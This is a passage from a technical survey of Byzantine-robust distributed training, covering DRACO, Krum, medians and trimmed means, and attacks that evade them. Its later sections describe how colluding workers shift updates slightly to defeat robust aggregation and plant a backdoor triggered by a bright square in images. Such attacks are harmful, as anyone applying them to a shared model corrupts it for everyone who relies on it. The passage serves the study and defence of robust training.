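Meeting the requirement takes many more workers as d grows. Suppose three workers propose the corners A, B and C of a triangle, and an unknown one of them is Byzantine. If A is Byzantine, the answer must lie on side BC; if B is, on side AC; and if C is, on side AB. The three sides share no point, so even a trusted server could not find an answer that is right in all three cases. A fourth worker solves the problem in two dimensions. In d dimensions, the minimum is (d + 1)f + 1 workers, or (d + 2)f + 1 if there is no limit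 on delays. With a single parameter, a trusted server would need 2f + 1, as with the median. For a model with 100 million parameters, tolerating one Byzantine worker would take more than 100 million workers.

The computation is just as impractical. Blanchard and colleagues point out that each computer in Mendes and Herlihy's method does work that grows as n to the power d. With ten workers and 100 parameters, that is 10¹⁰⁰. They consider this reasonable for robots that have to meet at a point in two or three dimensions, but not for models, which at the time had up to 160 billion parameters. They also object that such methods assume a limited set of possible vectors, so that at least f + 1 honest workers propose the same one, which would require much redundant work. Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022), in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, likewise say that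 the two landmark solutions need exponential computation.

The convex hull condition is also poorly suited to training, because a single extreme honest update satisfies it, while the server needs a vector close to the honest average. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) finds that existing rules for choosing a vector in the "safe area", where the hull condition is sure to hold, can approximate that average arbitrarily badly. Its main algorithm satisfies a weaker condition, that each entry of the answer lies within the range of the honest vectors' corresponding entries. The zero vector in the example above meets this condition. Researchers on robust training have mostly dropped the hull condition too, and require only that the result be close enough to the true gradient.

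### Why honest gradients can't be compared by vote

A vote can expose a faulty replica because honest replicas return the same bits. Voting doesn't work on stochastic gradients, because each worker uses different examples and so even honest workers send different values. In the earlier example, the honest workers sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so no value had more than one vote. The fifth worker's −9.2 stands out, but if that worker had sent 0.7, the server could not have known whether the worker was faulty or had used unusual examples.

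Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to apply replication to training and rejected both. In the first, the workers agree on a sample of data, and each computes the whole update from it. Every honest worker would get the same answer, but 256 workers would do 256 times the necessary computation, so there would be no point in distributing the work. In the second, the workers divide the data and agree on which update to apply. But a Byzantine worker might have proposed that update, and the others could not check that it was computed correctly from real data without repeating the computation.

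They left the individual updates unchecked and looked for a way to combine them that a minority can't control. Another group instead found a way to repeat only part of the work.

### DRACO: voting within small groups

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) assigns each portion of the batch to 2f + 1 workers. With 15 workers and f = 1, there are five groups of three. All three workers in a group compute the gradient on the same examples, so the two or three honest ones send identical vectors. The server takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the five winning vectors. Even if all f Byzantine workers are in the same group, the other f + 1 members outvote them.

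Because the result is the exact sum of the correct gradients, the model is the same as it would be without an attack. Any proof that a training method converges still applies, whatever the optimiser or the shape of the loss. The guarantee holds even if the attackers work together and know all the data and the defence, but there can be at most f of them, and the server must be trustworthy.

Chen, Wang and colleagues prove that exact recovery is impossible with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient on average. If only 2f workers compute the gradient on some example, and f of them report one value while the other f report another, either half could be Byzantine, so the server can't tell which value is correct.

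They describe a second scheme, which uses the same number of copies without separate groups. It arranges the portions of the batch in a circle and gives each worker 2f + 1 consecutive ones. Each worker sends a single weighted sum of its gradients. The weights are chosen so that the workers' vectors, if all are correct, together satisfy a set of 2f equations. If up to f vectors are wrong, they violate these equations in a pattern that identifies the workers that sent them. The server discards those vectors and reconstructs the full sum from the rest, much as an error-correcting code repairs damaged data.

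In one experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier called ResNet-152 on 45 workers, five of which sent a vector with the same large negative number in every entry. The average times in seconds for one step were:

| | Ordinary average | DRACO with group voting | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing gradients | 1.64 | 20.81 | 1.72 |
| Communication | 27.99 | 39.36 | 39.74 |
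| Encoding and combining updates | 0.09 | 7.98 | 212.31 |
| Total | 29.72 | 68.15 | 253.77 |

Tolerating five Byzantine workers requires 11 copies of each gradient, and computing the gradients took almost 13 times as long. The whole step took only 2.3 times as long because the rented Amazon machines, which had no GPUs, spent most of their time on communication. On a cluster that spends most of its time on computation, a step would take roughly 11 times as long. The geometric median was slower than DRACO mainly because it takes long to calculate, so DRACO may not be faster than rules that need less computation. In some other runs, the geometric median also failed to reach DRACO's accuracy.

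The number of copies the server needs depends on how many workers are Byzantine, not their share of the total. One Byzantine worker requires three copies whether there are 15 workers or 15,000. But if a tenth of 256 workers may be Byzantine, f is 25 and the server needs 51 copies, so the 256 workers do the useful work of about five. With 255 workers and f = 127, every worker has to process the entire batch, which is the full replication that Blanchard and colleagues had rejected.

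The vote also requires honest workers to produce exactly the same bits. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, if you start with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. The workers in a group therefore have to do their arithmetic in the same order and use the same random numbers, as engineers must when they repeat a computation to catch a faulty chip. The workers also need the same examples, which rules out the scheme if they can't share their data for privacy reasons.

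### Why the limit is a half instead of a third

Robust training methods commonly tolerate any number of Byzantine workers below half, while the generals without signatures need more than two thirds to be loyal. The difference comes from the server. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, each worker sends its vector only to the server, and the server sends the same new parameters to everyone. A Byzantine worker can lie to the server, but it can't send conflicting messages to different recipients in the same round. All honest workers therefore end up with the same result, whereas the generals have to exchange many messages to agree.

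Even without equivocation, the server needs an honest majority to get a sensible answer from its list of vectors. The example with six numbers showed this limit, since nothing in the data revealed which half was corrupt. The median needs n ≥ 2f + 1. Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, comes with a slightly stricter condition, 2f + 2 < n, and they left open whether it could be relaxed.

Without a server, the workers face the generals' problem again. Suppose two honest workers have gradients of 1.0 and 1.2 and exchange them directly, and a Byzantine worker sends 0 to the first and 5 to the second. The first worker's median is 1.0 and the second's is 1.2. Both values are reasonable, but the two copies of the model now differ. The workers then compute gradients at different parameters, and the Byzantine worker can widen the gap at every step, just as the faulty clock pulled two good clocks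 apart.

The server also has to know when to stop waiting. Blanchard and colleagues replace a missing vector with zeros. Chen, Su and Xu wait for all the workers and substitute an arbitrary value for any that send nothing. Both methods depend on synchronous rounds, since without a time limit the server can't know whether a message is missing or late. If it has to continue after n − f updates, the same arithmetic applies as for Castro and Liskov's replicas. With five workers and f = 2, the server would continue after three updates, two of which might be Byzantine. It needs seven workers to guarantee an honest majority, with at least three honest updates among the five it receives. A trusted server that can't wait for everyone therefore needs 3f + 1 workers, even though nobody can equivocate.

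A trusted server and synchronous rounds are still common assumptions. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) makes both assumptions for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model while keeping their own data. In this scheme, each participant reports its loss along with its gradient, and a Byzantine participant may falsify both.

The server needs fewer honest workers if it has trustworthy data of its own. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives a trusted server such data. Its method needs only one honest participant besides the server, and it does not need to know how many of the others are malicious. The argument for an honest majority assumes that the server has only the updates to go by, so it does not apply here. The server can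 check which updates fit its own data, although this presumably works less well if those data differ from what the honest workers hold.

The minimum number of participants therefore depends on several assumptions besides the number of Byzantine ones:

| Setting | Minimum to tolerate f Byzantine participants |
|---|---|
| Generals with unsigned messages | 3f + 1 |
| Replicas with unpredictable delays, signed or unsigned messages | 3f + 1 |
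| Workers and a trusted server that can wait for every update | 2f + 1 |
| Workers and a trusted server that can't wait for every update | 3f + 1 |
| Workers and a trusted server with its own trustworthy data | f + 1 |
| Workers and a trusted server whose answer must lie in the honest convex hull | (d + 1)f + 1 |

### When the servers may be Byzantine too

A Byzantine server can do more harm than a Byzantine worker because it can write anything into the parameters, whatever rule it is meant to apply. Blanchard and colleagues mention in a footnote that state machine replication can remove this weak point. A server's work suits replication much better than a worker's. The aggregation rule F is deterministic, so honest server replicas that agree on the n vectors all compute the same step.

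In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) object that replication needs several rounds of messages at every step, and that with large models the extra communication can cancel the benefit of distributing the work. Castro and Liskov's protocol keeps the votes small by including only a short digest of each request. But with four servers, each would still have to receive every worker's full vector, which would quadruple the traffic from the workers.

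A less resource-intensive approach is to let the honest servers' models differ slightly but keep them close together. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) began this line of research in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* and noted that all earlier methods had relied on a trusted server. In an early system called GuanYu, the servers combine the workers' gradients with a robust rule, and each worker takes the median of the models it receives from several servers. GuanYu works even when message delays have no limit, but it needs many machines, three rounds of communication per step instead of two, and an assumption about how far apart the honest servers' models can be.

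With several servers, a Byzantine server can equivocate by sending different models to different workers, and a Byzantine worker can do so by sending different updates to different servers. The honest servers then compute different steps even though they all follow the same rule, and their models drift apart.

LiuBei, a system from El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, assumes a known limit on delays to save communication. It needs 2f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers and, separately, 3f + 1 servers to tolerate f Byzantine servers. In most steps, each worker downloads the model from only one server and applies two tests. The first checks that the downloaded model is close to the one the worker estimated from its own gradient. The second checks how fast the gradient changes as the model changes, compared with earlier models that passed. If a model fails either test, the worker tries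 another server, so it downloads at most f + 1 models. At regular intervals, all the servers exchange their models and combine them with a robust rule, which limits how far the models drift apart.

The larger number of servers is needed for the tests. If workers combined the models from all the servers at every step, 2f + 1 servers would be enough, but each worker would have to download every model. In experiments, LiuBei took about 24% longer to converge than ordinary TensorFlow and lost around 5% in accuracy. Its throughput was 70% higher than GuanYu's.

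The 2020 conference version of *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* describes ByzSGD, a system that normally needs no extra rounds of communication but sends more messages. ByzSGD took about 32% longer to converge than ordinary TensorFlow. Its throughput overhead ranged from 24% to 176% with a limit on delays and from 28% to 220% without one. These overheads are far higher than the 3% that Castro and Liskov measured for a file service.

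*Fantastyc* (2024) uses a blockchain, a shared list of records that participants can add to but not alter. Since everyone reads the same list, a server can't show different models to different participants. The design needs 3f + 1 servers, partly because some may be slow. The servers still can't check whether an update came from legitimate training data, so *Fantastyc* also uses a robust aggregation rule, which needs at least 2f + 1 participants in each round to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

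## Aggregation rules that tolerate a corrupted minority

DRACO recovers the exact sum of the correct gradients, but only because several workers compute each one. If every worker uses different examples, the server can only compare each update with the others. It can still replace the average with a function whose output a minority can't change much, and researchers have proposed many such functions since 2017.

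### What a robust rule can guarantee

Ideally, the rule would return the average of the honest updates. No rule can always do this, even with a large honest majority. Suppose four of five workers send 0, one sends 1, and one of the five is Byzantine. If the Byzantine worker sent the 1, the honest average is 0. If it sent one of the zeros, the honest average is 1/4. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

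Definitions of robustness therefore allow some error. The 2017 definition by Blanchard and colleagues is mainly about direction. It treats honest updates as random vectors whose expected value is the true gradient g. The rule's output F is then random too, and its expected value, E[F], has to satisfy

⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

for some angle α below 90 degrees. The angle brackets stand for the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors point less than 90 degrees apart, so a small step against E[F] still lowers the loss. The condition holds, for example, if E[F] lies within a distance r of g and r is less than the length of g. In that case sin α is r/‖g‖.

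A rule can have the right expected value and still vary wildly from step to step. One that returned 1,000,001 half the time and −999,999 the other half would have an expected value of 1, but it would throw the model back and forth. A second condition excludes such rules by limiting the expected values of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴, called moments, in terms of the same moments for honest updates.

Whether a rule meets this definition depends on how noisy the gradients are. Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed a definition in 2022 that applies to any n vectors, wherever they come from. Take any group S of n − f workers and let ḡ be the average of their updates. The rule is "resilient averaging" with coefficient λ if, for every such group,

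‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖ ≤ λ · (the largest distance between two updates in S)

That largest distance is the group's diameter. The inequality holds for every group, so it holds for the honest one, even though the server can't identify it. The error is therefore at most λ times the diameter of the honest updates.

If all the honest updates are identical, their diameter is zero and the rule must return exactly their value, as a majority vote would. Clipping each update before averaging fails this test. A threshold of 1 leaves four honest updates of 0.5 and a Byzantine update of −1 unchanged, so the rule returns 0.2 instead of 0.5. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that averaging the n − f shortest updates also fails. If four honest workers send 1 and the Byzantine worker sends 0, that rule keeps the 0, drops a 1 and returns 0.75.

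The example with four zeros generalizes to a lower limit for λ. Suppose f of the n workers send 1 and the rest send 0. The zeros form a group of n − f with a diameter of zero, so the rule must return 0. But any group of n − f that contains all the ones has an average of f/(n − f) and a diameter of 1. No rule can therefore have a λ below f/(n − f), which is 1/4 when one of five workers is Byzantine.

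This definition also implies that a majority of workers must be honest. If f is 2 and two of four workers send 0 while the other two send 1, each matching pair has a diameter of zero, so the rule would have to return both 0 and 1. *dSTAR*, a paper on training with slow and Byzantine workers, calls the limit n > 2f the optimal breakdown point.

### The median and the trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter separately. To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n numbers that the workers sent for each parameter and keeps the middle one. In the earlier example with five workers, the sorted numbers are −9.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0, close to the honest workers' average of 1.05.

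To compute the trimmed mean, the server takes the same sorted list, discards the f lowest and f highest numbers, and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, it drops −9.2 and 1.2 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which gives 1.0. It trims both ends, losing an honest value, because the bad one could be at either end. If the Byzantine worker sends a million instead, the server drops 0.9 and the million and gets 1.1. Any Byzantine number that remains after trimming lies between two honest ones, so it can't do much harm.

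Xie and colleagues combine the two ideas in the "mean around median". For each parameter, the server averages the n − f numbers closest to the median. In the example, these are the four uncorrupted numbers, so the result is 1.05.

For a single parameter, the trimmed mean has a coefficient of exactly f/(n − f), so no rule has a better guarantee. In the example, the honest diameter is 0.3, so the error can be at most a quarter of that, or 0.075. The actual error is 0.05. With many parameters, small errors in the separate entries combine into a longer error vector, and the guarantee becomes much weaker.

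### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to the updates. It treats each update as a whole, and when there is only one parameter, it is the ordinary median.

The geometric median is the point where the pulls from all the updates cancel, with distant updates pulling no harder than near ones. Suppose four honest workers send (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to (0, 0), and a Byzantine worker sends (1,000,000, 0). The ordinary average of all five is (200,000, 0), but the geometric median is only about (0.58, 0). At that point, the pulls from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel, and the other two honest updates together pull left as hard as the Byzantine one pulls right. Moving the Byzantine update farther to the right would not change the geometric median.

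There is no general formula for the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. A common method starts from the average, then repeatedly computes a weighted average in which each update's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the latest estimate. The Byzantine update's weight shrinks almost to nothing after the first few iterations.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues named their rule after Krum, a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The output is always one of the updates the server received:

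1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these squared distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score. In a tie, the worker with the lowest number wins.

In symbols, the score is

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to gᵢ. With five workers and f = 1, that means the two nearest:

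| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.05 |
| −9.2 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 206.05 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and the server returns 1.0 because it came from the worker with the lower number.

The score has to leave out distant updates. If it included all of them, the update closest to the overall average would win, and two Byzantine workers could exploit this together. Suppose the four honest workers send the same numbers as before and a fifth sends −1,000 only to move the average, which becomes −199.16. If a sixth worker then sends exactly −199.16, the average stays there and the sixth worker's update wins.

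This trick fails against Krum. Krum needs at least seven workers to tolerate two Byzantine ones, so suppose a fifth honest worker joins with a gradient of 1.3. Each score now covers the three nearest updates. The update of −199.16 has a score of about 120,000, and the best honest score is 0.06.

The number n − f − 2 comes from the proof. There are n − 1 other updates, so each score leaves out the f + 1 farthest. Only f workers are Byzantine, so at least one of the updates left out of an honest update's score is also honest. Any Byzantine update that counts towards that score is therefore no farther away than some honest one, so the distances between honest updates limit how much Byzantine workers can raise the score. A Byzantine update can win only if its own score is at least as low. At least n − 2f − 2 of the updates counted in its score are honest, and the condition 2f + 2 < n ensures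 that there is at least one. The winner therefore has to be close to an honest update, even if a Byzantine worker sent it.

Farhadkhani and colleagues relaxed this condition by changing one step. Their variant, Krum*, computes the score over the n − f − 1 nearest updates, and they prove that it works for any f below n/2.

The guarantee for the original Krum also requires the honest gradients to be accurate enough:

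η · √d · σ < ‖g‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one entry of an honest update, so √d · σ is the typical length of the noise in the whole vector. The factor η depends on n and f:

η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

The true gradient has to be about 4.2 times as long as the noise in a single worker's update when one worker in five is Byzantine, 14 times as long when six in 20 are, and 44 times as long when 25 in 256 are.

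For a model with 70 billion parameters, √d is about 265,000, so noise that is negligible in each entry can still add up to a long vector. If the gradient is spread evenly over the parameters, its length also grows with √d. The condition then compares a typical entry of the gradient with the noise in that entry, but the factor of 44 remains. A worker can reduce σ by using more examples, but halving σ takes four times as many. If the noise is initially as long as the gradient, meeting the condition with 256 workers would take more than 1,900 times as many examples per worker.

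Even then, the condition fails near a minimum, where g approaches zero. The convergence theorem of Blanchard and colleagues therefore guarantees only that x reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with this threshold. Larger batches shrink the region but allow fewer steps for the same amount of computation. *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2024) finds that the batch size with the best theoretical guarantee grows with the fraction of Byzantine workers.

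### Minimum-diameter averaging and Multi-Krum

In minimum-diameter averaging, the server lists every group of n − f updates, finds each group's diameter (the largest distance between any two of its updates), and averages the group with the smallest diameter. With five workers and f = 1, there are five groups. The group of four honest updates has a diameter of 0.3 and every other group has a diameter of at least 10.3, so the server returns 1.05, the exact average of the honest updates.

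A less extreme corrupted update can get into the chosen group. If the Byzantine worker sends 0.85, the group 0.85, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 has a diameter of only 0.25. The server averages them and gets 0.9625, an error of 0.0875.

The error can't become much larger. The chosen group and the honest group differ in at most f updates, and when f is below n/2 they share at least one. Neither group is wider than the honest diameter, so every update in one is within two honest diameters of every update in the other. Swapping f of the n − f updates therefore moves the average by at most 2f/(n − f) honest diameters. In the example, that limit is 0.15.

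The number of groups can make this rule impractical. There are 38,760 groups with 20 workers and f = 6, and about 3 × 10³⁴ with 256 workers and f = 25. Blanchard and colleagues considered the rule but rejected it because it required too much computation. Farhadkhani and colleagues ran it only when the number of groups was manageable.

Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, also averages many updates but avoids the search. The server scores the updates as in Krum and averages the m with the lowest scores. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and setting m = n gives the ordinary average. With m = n − f, the server averages the four honest updates in the example and gets 1.05.

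### Comparing the guarantees

Farhadkhani and colleagues derive a coefficient for each of these rules, but in place of Krum they use Krum*, which modifies Krum's scores. In the table, Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d. The last two columns give the formulas' values for 256 workers and any model with more than about a thousand parameters.

| Rule | Coefficient λ | f = 1 | f = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
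| Minimum-diameter averaging | 2f/(n − f) | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| Multi-Krum*, m = n − f | (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · f/(n − f) | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| Trimmed mean | Δ · f/(n − f) | 0.13 | 3.3 |
| Mean around median | 2Δ · f/(n − f) | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Krum* | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Δ · n/(2(n − f)) | 16 | 17 |
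| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − f) | 0.004 | 0.11 |

Multi-Krum* has almost the same guarantee as minimum-diameter averaging and takes a tiny fraction of the computation. Krum*'s guarantee is surprisingly weak. An honest worker's update is never more than one diameter from the honest average, so a server that could trust a single worker would get a stronger guarantee by using that worker's update alone.

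These are worst-case limits over every possible set of vectors, and real errors may be much smaller. But the coefficients also appear in Farhadkhani and colleagues' convergence guarantees for training in which workers send running averages of their gradients. When f is small, minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and the mean around median benefit from extra workers, much as the ordinary average does. For the two medians and Krum*, the bound gets worse as n grows.

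The pessimistic bound covers almost any kind of noise. If the noise is normally distributed and n is large, the variance of a coordinate-wise median is only about 1.57 times that of the average, so it also shrinks as workers join. Krum lacks this advantage because it returns one worker's update, including most of that worker's noise.

### The experiments of 2017

The conference paper on Krum, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, included experiments with small networks. A patent application by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020), *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, describes similar tests in detail. The tasks were recognising spam emails and recognising handwritten digits. "Gaussian" attackers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in every entry. "Omniscient" attackers computed an accurate gradient from the whole data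 set, reversed it and multiplied it by a large number.

In the first test, 20 workers trained a network with two hidden layers to recognise spam, and each honest worker used three emails per step. When a third of the workers sent random vectors, training with the ordinary average did not converge, while training with Krum worked as well as it did without an attack. With no attackers, however, the network learned faster with the average than with Krum.

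The next test measured how much larger batches would help by recording the error after 500 steps at different batch sizes, with either no attackers or 45% omniscient ones. Once each worker used 20 examples per step, Krum under attack was as accurate as ordinary averaging with no attack. This held for both tasks, and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, behaved similarly on the digits. If this test also had 20 workers, nine of them were Byzantine, one more than the condition 2f + 2 < n allows. The good result would then be evidence about this particular attack, but the proof would not cover it.

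Multi-Krum with m = n − f did best. With a third of the workers sending random vectors, it learned as efficiently as averaging did without an attack. When there were no attackers, it was about as fast as averaging.

To speed up early training, Blanchard and colleagues also tested a mixture that uses the ordinary average with probability 1/t at step t and Krum otherwise. It withstood the random vectors about as well as Krum. It looks unsafe against a determined attacker, because over 500 steps the server would use the average about seven times, including at the first step, and a single enormous update at any of those steps could derail training.

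The conference reviewers of Blanchard and colleagues' paper doubted how much these results proved. One noted that the data sets, 4,601 emails and 60,000 digits, were small enough for a single machine, and that 500 steps was an early stage of training. The same reviewer asked how the server was supposed to know f when it set m to n − f. Another voted against the paper because Krum did much worse than averaging when no worker was Byzantine, and considered a failure rate of one third extremely high.

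Xie and colleagues separately compared the rules using 20 workers and handwritten digits. When no worker was Byzantine, the differences were tiny. Multi-Krum, the geometric median and the mean around median matched the average, the coordinate-wise median was slightly slower, and Krum was among the slowest. A blind attack with six random vectors ruined the average, but the geometric median and the mean around median performed as if there were no attack. Krum was again among the worst. Both sets of experiments used crude attacks with enormous vectors, which are the easiest kind to exclude.

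### What the rules cost when every worker is honest

Robust aggregation discards useful information at every step, even when no one attacks. With 256 honest workers, Krum keeps one update and discards the other 255. If their noise is independent, the typical error of one update is 16 times that of the average of all 256, so most of the computation is wasted. The trimmed mean with f = 25 uses 206 of the 256 values for each parameter. Choosing a larger f for safety discards more good data, but the protection may fail if f is too small.

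In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) present Multi-Bulyan, a rule meant to tolerate Byzantine workers with little loss of learning speed. They prove that when f of the n workers are Byzantine, it learns at (n − f)/n times the speed of averaging, which is about 90% for 25 Byzantine workers in 256. However, it needs at least 4f + 3 workers.

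Robust rules can also distort the result. If three honest workers send −1, −1 and 5, as in the earlier clipping example, their average is 1 but their median is −1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The server can't tell an unusual but informative update from a corrupted one. Adding workers doesn't remove this error if the noise is lopsided, because its median and mean still differ.

A server could avoid waiting for slow workers by applying each gradient as soon as it arrives, but *dSTAR* points out that each step then uses less data and is noisier, and that some gradients are out of date.

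The rules differ greatly in how much arithmetic they require. According to Xie and colleagues, a coordinate-wise median takes time proportional to n · d on average, as an ordinary mean does, and the geometric median takes nearly the same. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its running time grows with n² · d. With 1,000 workers, there are 499,500 pairs. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the server would compute about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ squared differences at every step, roughly 500 times the number of additions needed for a mean.

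### Moving 140 terabytes per step

All of these rules need the individual updates, but an all-reduce delivers only their sum, which isn't enough to compute a median or the distances between updates.

At two bytes per parameter, one update for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so 1,000 workers produce 140 terabytes per step. A single server with a 400-gigabit-per-second link would need about 47 minutes just to receive all the updates. In a ring all-reduce over links of the same speed, each worker would send about 280 gigabytes, which takes less than six seconds.

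A server that only averages doesn't need to store 140 terabytes, because it can add each update to a running total and then delete it. A server that runs Krum or a median can't do this. With a coordinate-wise rule such as the median, it can process the parameters in blocks, collecting all 1,000 values for each parameter in a block before moving on to the next block. But Krum can't select an update until the server has computed the distances over all the parameters.

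Engineers could reduce the volume by averaging within groups first. If 1,000 workers form 20 groups of 50, each group can use an ordinary all-reduce, and the server receives only 20 vectors, or 2.8 terabytes. But one Byzantine worker corrupts its group's average. A median over the 20 group averages can tolerate at most nine corrupted averages, so the guarantee covers nine Byzantine workers instead of 499.

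Another option is to divide the parameters among the workers, as Wan, Qi and colleagues do, so that each worker acts as the server for its own slice. Each worker would receive all 1,000 versions of its 70 million parameters, compute their median and send the result to everyone. The total traffic is the same as in a ring all-reduce, so the 140 terabytes are no obstacle if the network can handle the message pattern. Krum can be divided this way too, because a squared distance is a sum over the parameters and each worker can compute the part for its slice.

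However, every worker is now also a server, so a Byzantine worker can write any values into its slice of 70 million parameters. The other workers would have to check its result, for example by having several workers compute each slice and vote, which multiplies the traffic again.

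## What a hidden minority can still do: gradient noise, memory and differing data

Robust rules guarantee that their output stays within a certain distance of the average honest update, and that distance is proportional to how much the honest updates differ. While the gradient is large, an error of that size usually can't reverse it. But the gradient shrinks as x approaches a minimum, while the noise from the random choice of examples does not. Eventually the permitted error is larger than the gradient, and a Byzantine minority can stop or reverse progress without sending anything that looks unusual.

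### When the error is longer than the gradient

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) give a small example in *Fall of Empires*. Three honest workers send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1. It is within the range of the honest values and only 0.2 from their average, but it has the wrong sign, so x moves uphill.

They conclude that a rule has to get the direction right, and that a limit on distance doesn't ensure this. Their condition is that the rule's expected output must not point against the true gradient g:

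⟨g, E[F]⟩ ≥ 0

The 2017 definition by Blanchard and colleagues had a similar condition, but Krum is guaranteed to meet it only while the gradient is several times as large as the noise.

Suppose a server takes the median of numbers from 25 workers, and 12 of them are Byzantine and send numbers far below all the honest ones. The median is the 13th smallest number, which is now the smallest of the 13 honest numbers. Xie and colleagues show that its expected value is at most g − σ/√12, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Once g falls below about 0.29σ, the median has the wrong sign on average, whatever the noise distribution. If the noise is normally distributed, the smallest of 13 values is typically 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack works once g falls below about 1.67σ, which happens much earlier in training.

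Krum excludes distant updates, so attackers have to send updates close to the others. In another example from *Fall of Empires*, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. With n = 9 and f = 3, each score covers the four nearest updates. For a Byzantine update, two of those four are exact copies at a distance of zero, and its score is 0.0244. The lowest honest score is higher, at 0.0304, because noise spreads the honest updates out, so Krum returns −0.1.

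### Two attacks from 2019

Xie and colleagues tested both weaknesses on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They trained a small network on 25 workers without interference for a while before the Byzantine workers began sending the honest average multiplied by −ε. With 12 Byzantine workers, training with the median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and it stalled at ε = 0, when they sent only zeros. With 11 Byzantine workers, training with Krum failed at small values of ε and even at ε = 1, but it withstood ε = 10. In Blanchard and colleagues' tests of Krum, the reversed vectors were long, and Krum can exclude long ones.

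These attackers had to know the honest average, but the Byzantine workers in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) do not. They use their own data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest numbers for each parameter, then all send the mean plus z standard deviations. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the Byzantine value becomes the median if two honest workers send higher numbers. The paper's formula allows z to be as large as 1.75 in this case.

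To find out how much a shift of this kind matters, they first applied it to every worker. (Their workers send new parameters after training locally, instead of gradients, but the server combines them in the same way.) The test accuracies in per cent were:

| Shift in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

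In the main CIFAR-10 test, a fifth of 51 workers shifted their numbers by one standard deviation (z = 1). Accuracy fell by 66% of its normal value with Krum, 52% with Bulyan (a rule that selects updates with Krum and then trims them) and 45% with a form of trimmed mean, but only 28% with the ordinary average. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when just 5% of the workers were Byzantine. By the formula above, a fifth of the workers are sure to capture the median only if z is about 0.5 or less, so the attack did harm well outside the range where success was certain.

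The average did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their numbers by one standard deviation, the average moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Robust rules discard the honest numbers on the opposite side that would have balanced the shift. But the server can't simply go back to averaging. Baruch and colleagues point out that the attackers could have one worker send enormous updates, in case the server averages, while the others continue the subtle attack.

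The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. In one test, 12 of the 51 workers trained the network to put any picture with a bright square in its top left corner into a class of their choosing. They kept their numbers within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Without an attack, the network's accuracy was 59.6%. The results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

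| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Marked pictures put in the attackers' class |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | 51.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | 52.5 | 95.1 |

An operator who didn't know what accuracy to expect might not notice the loss of four to eight points. The network had only about a million parameters, and the results cover only particular attacks and settings. In a different test on handwritten digits, with larger shifts, averaging was the rule that let the backdoor through completely.

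### Why the server needs a memory

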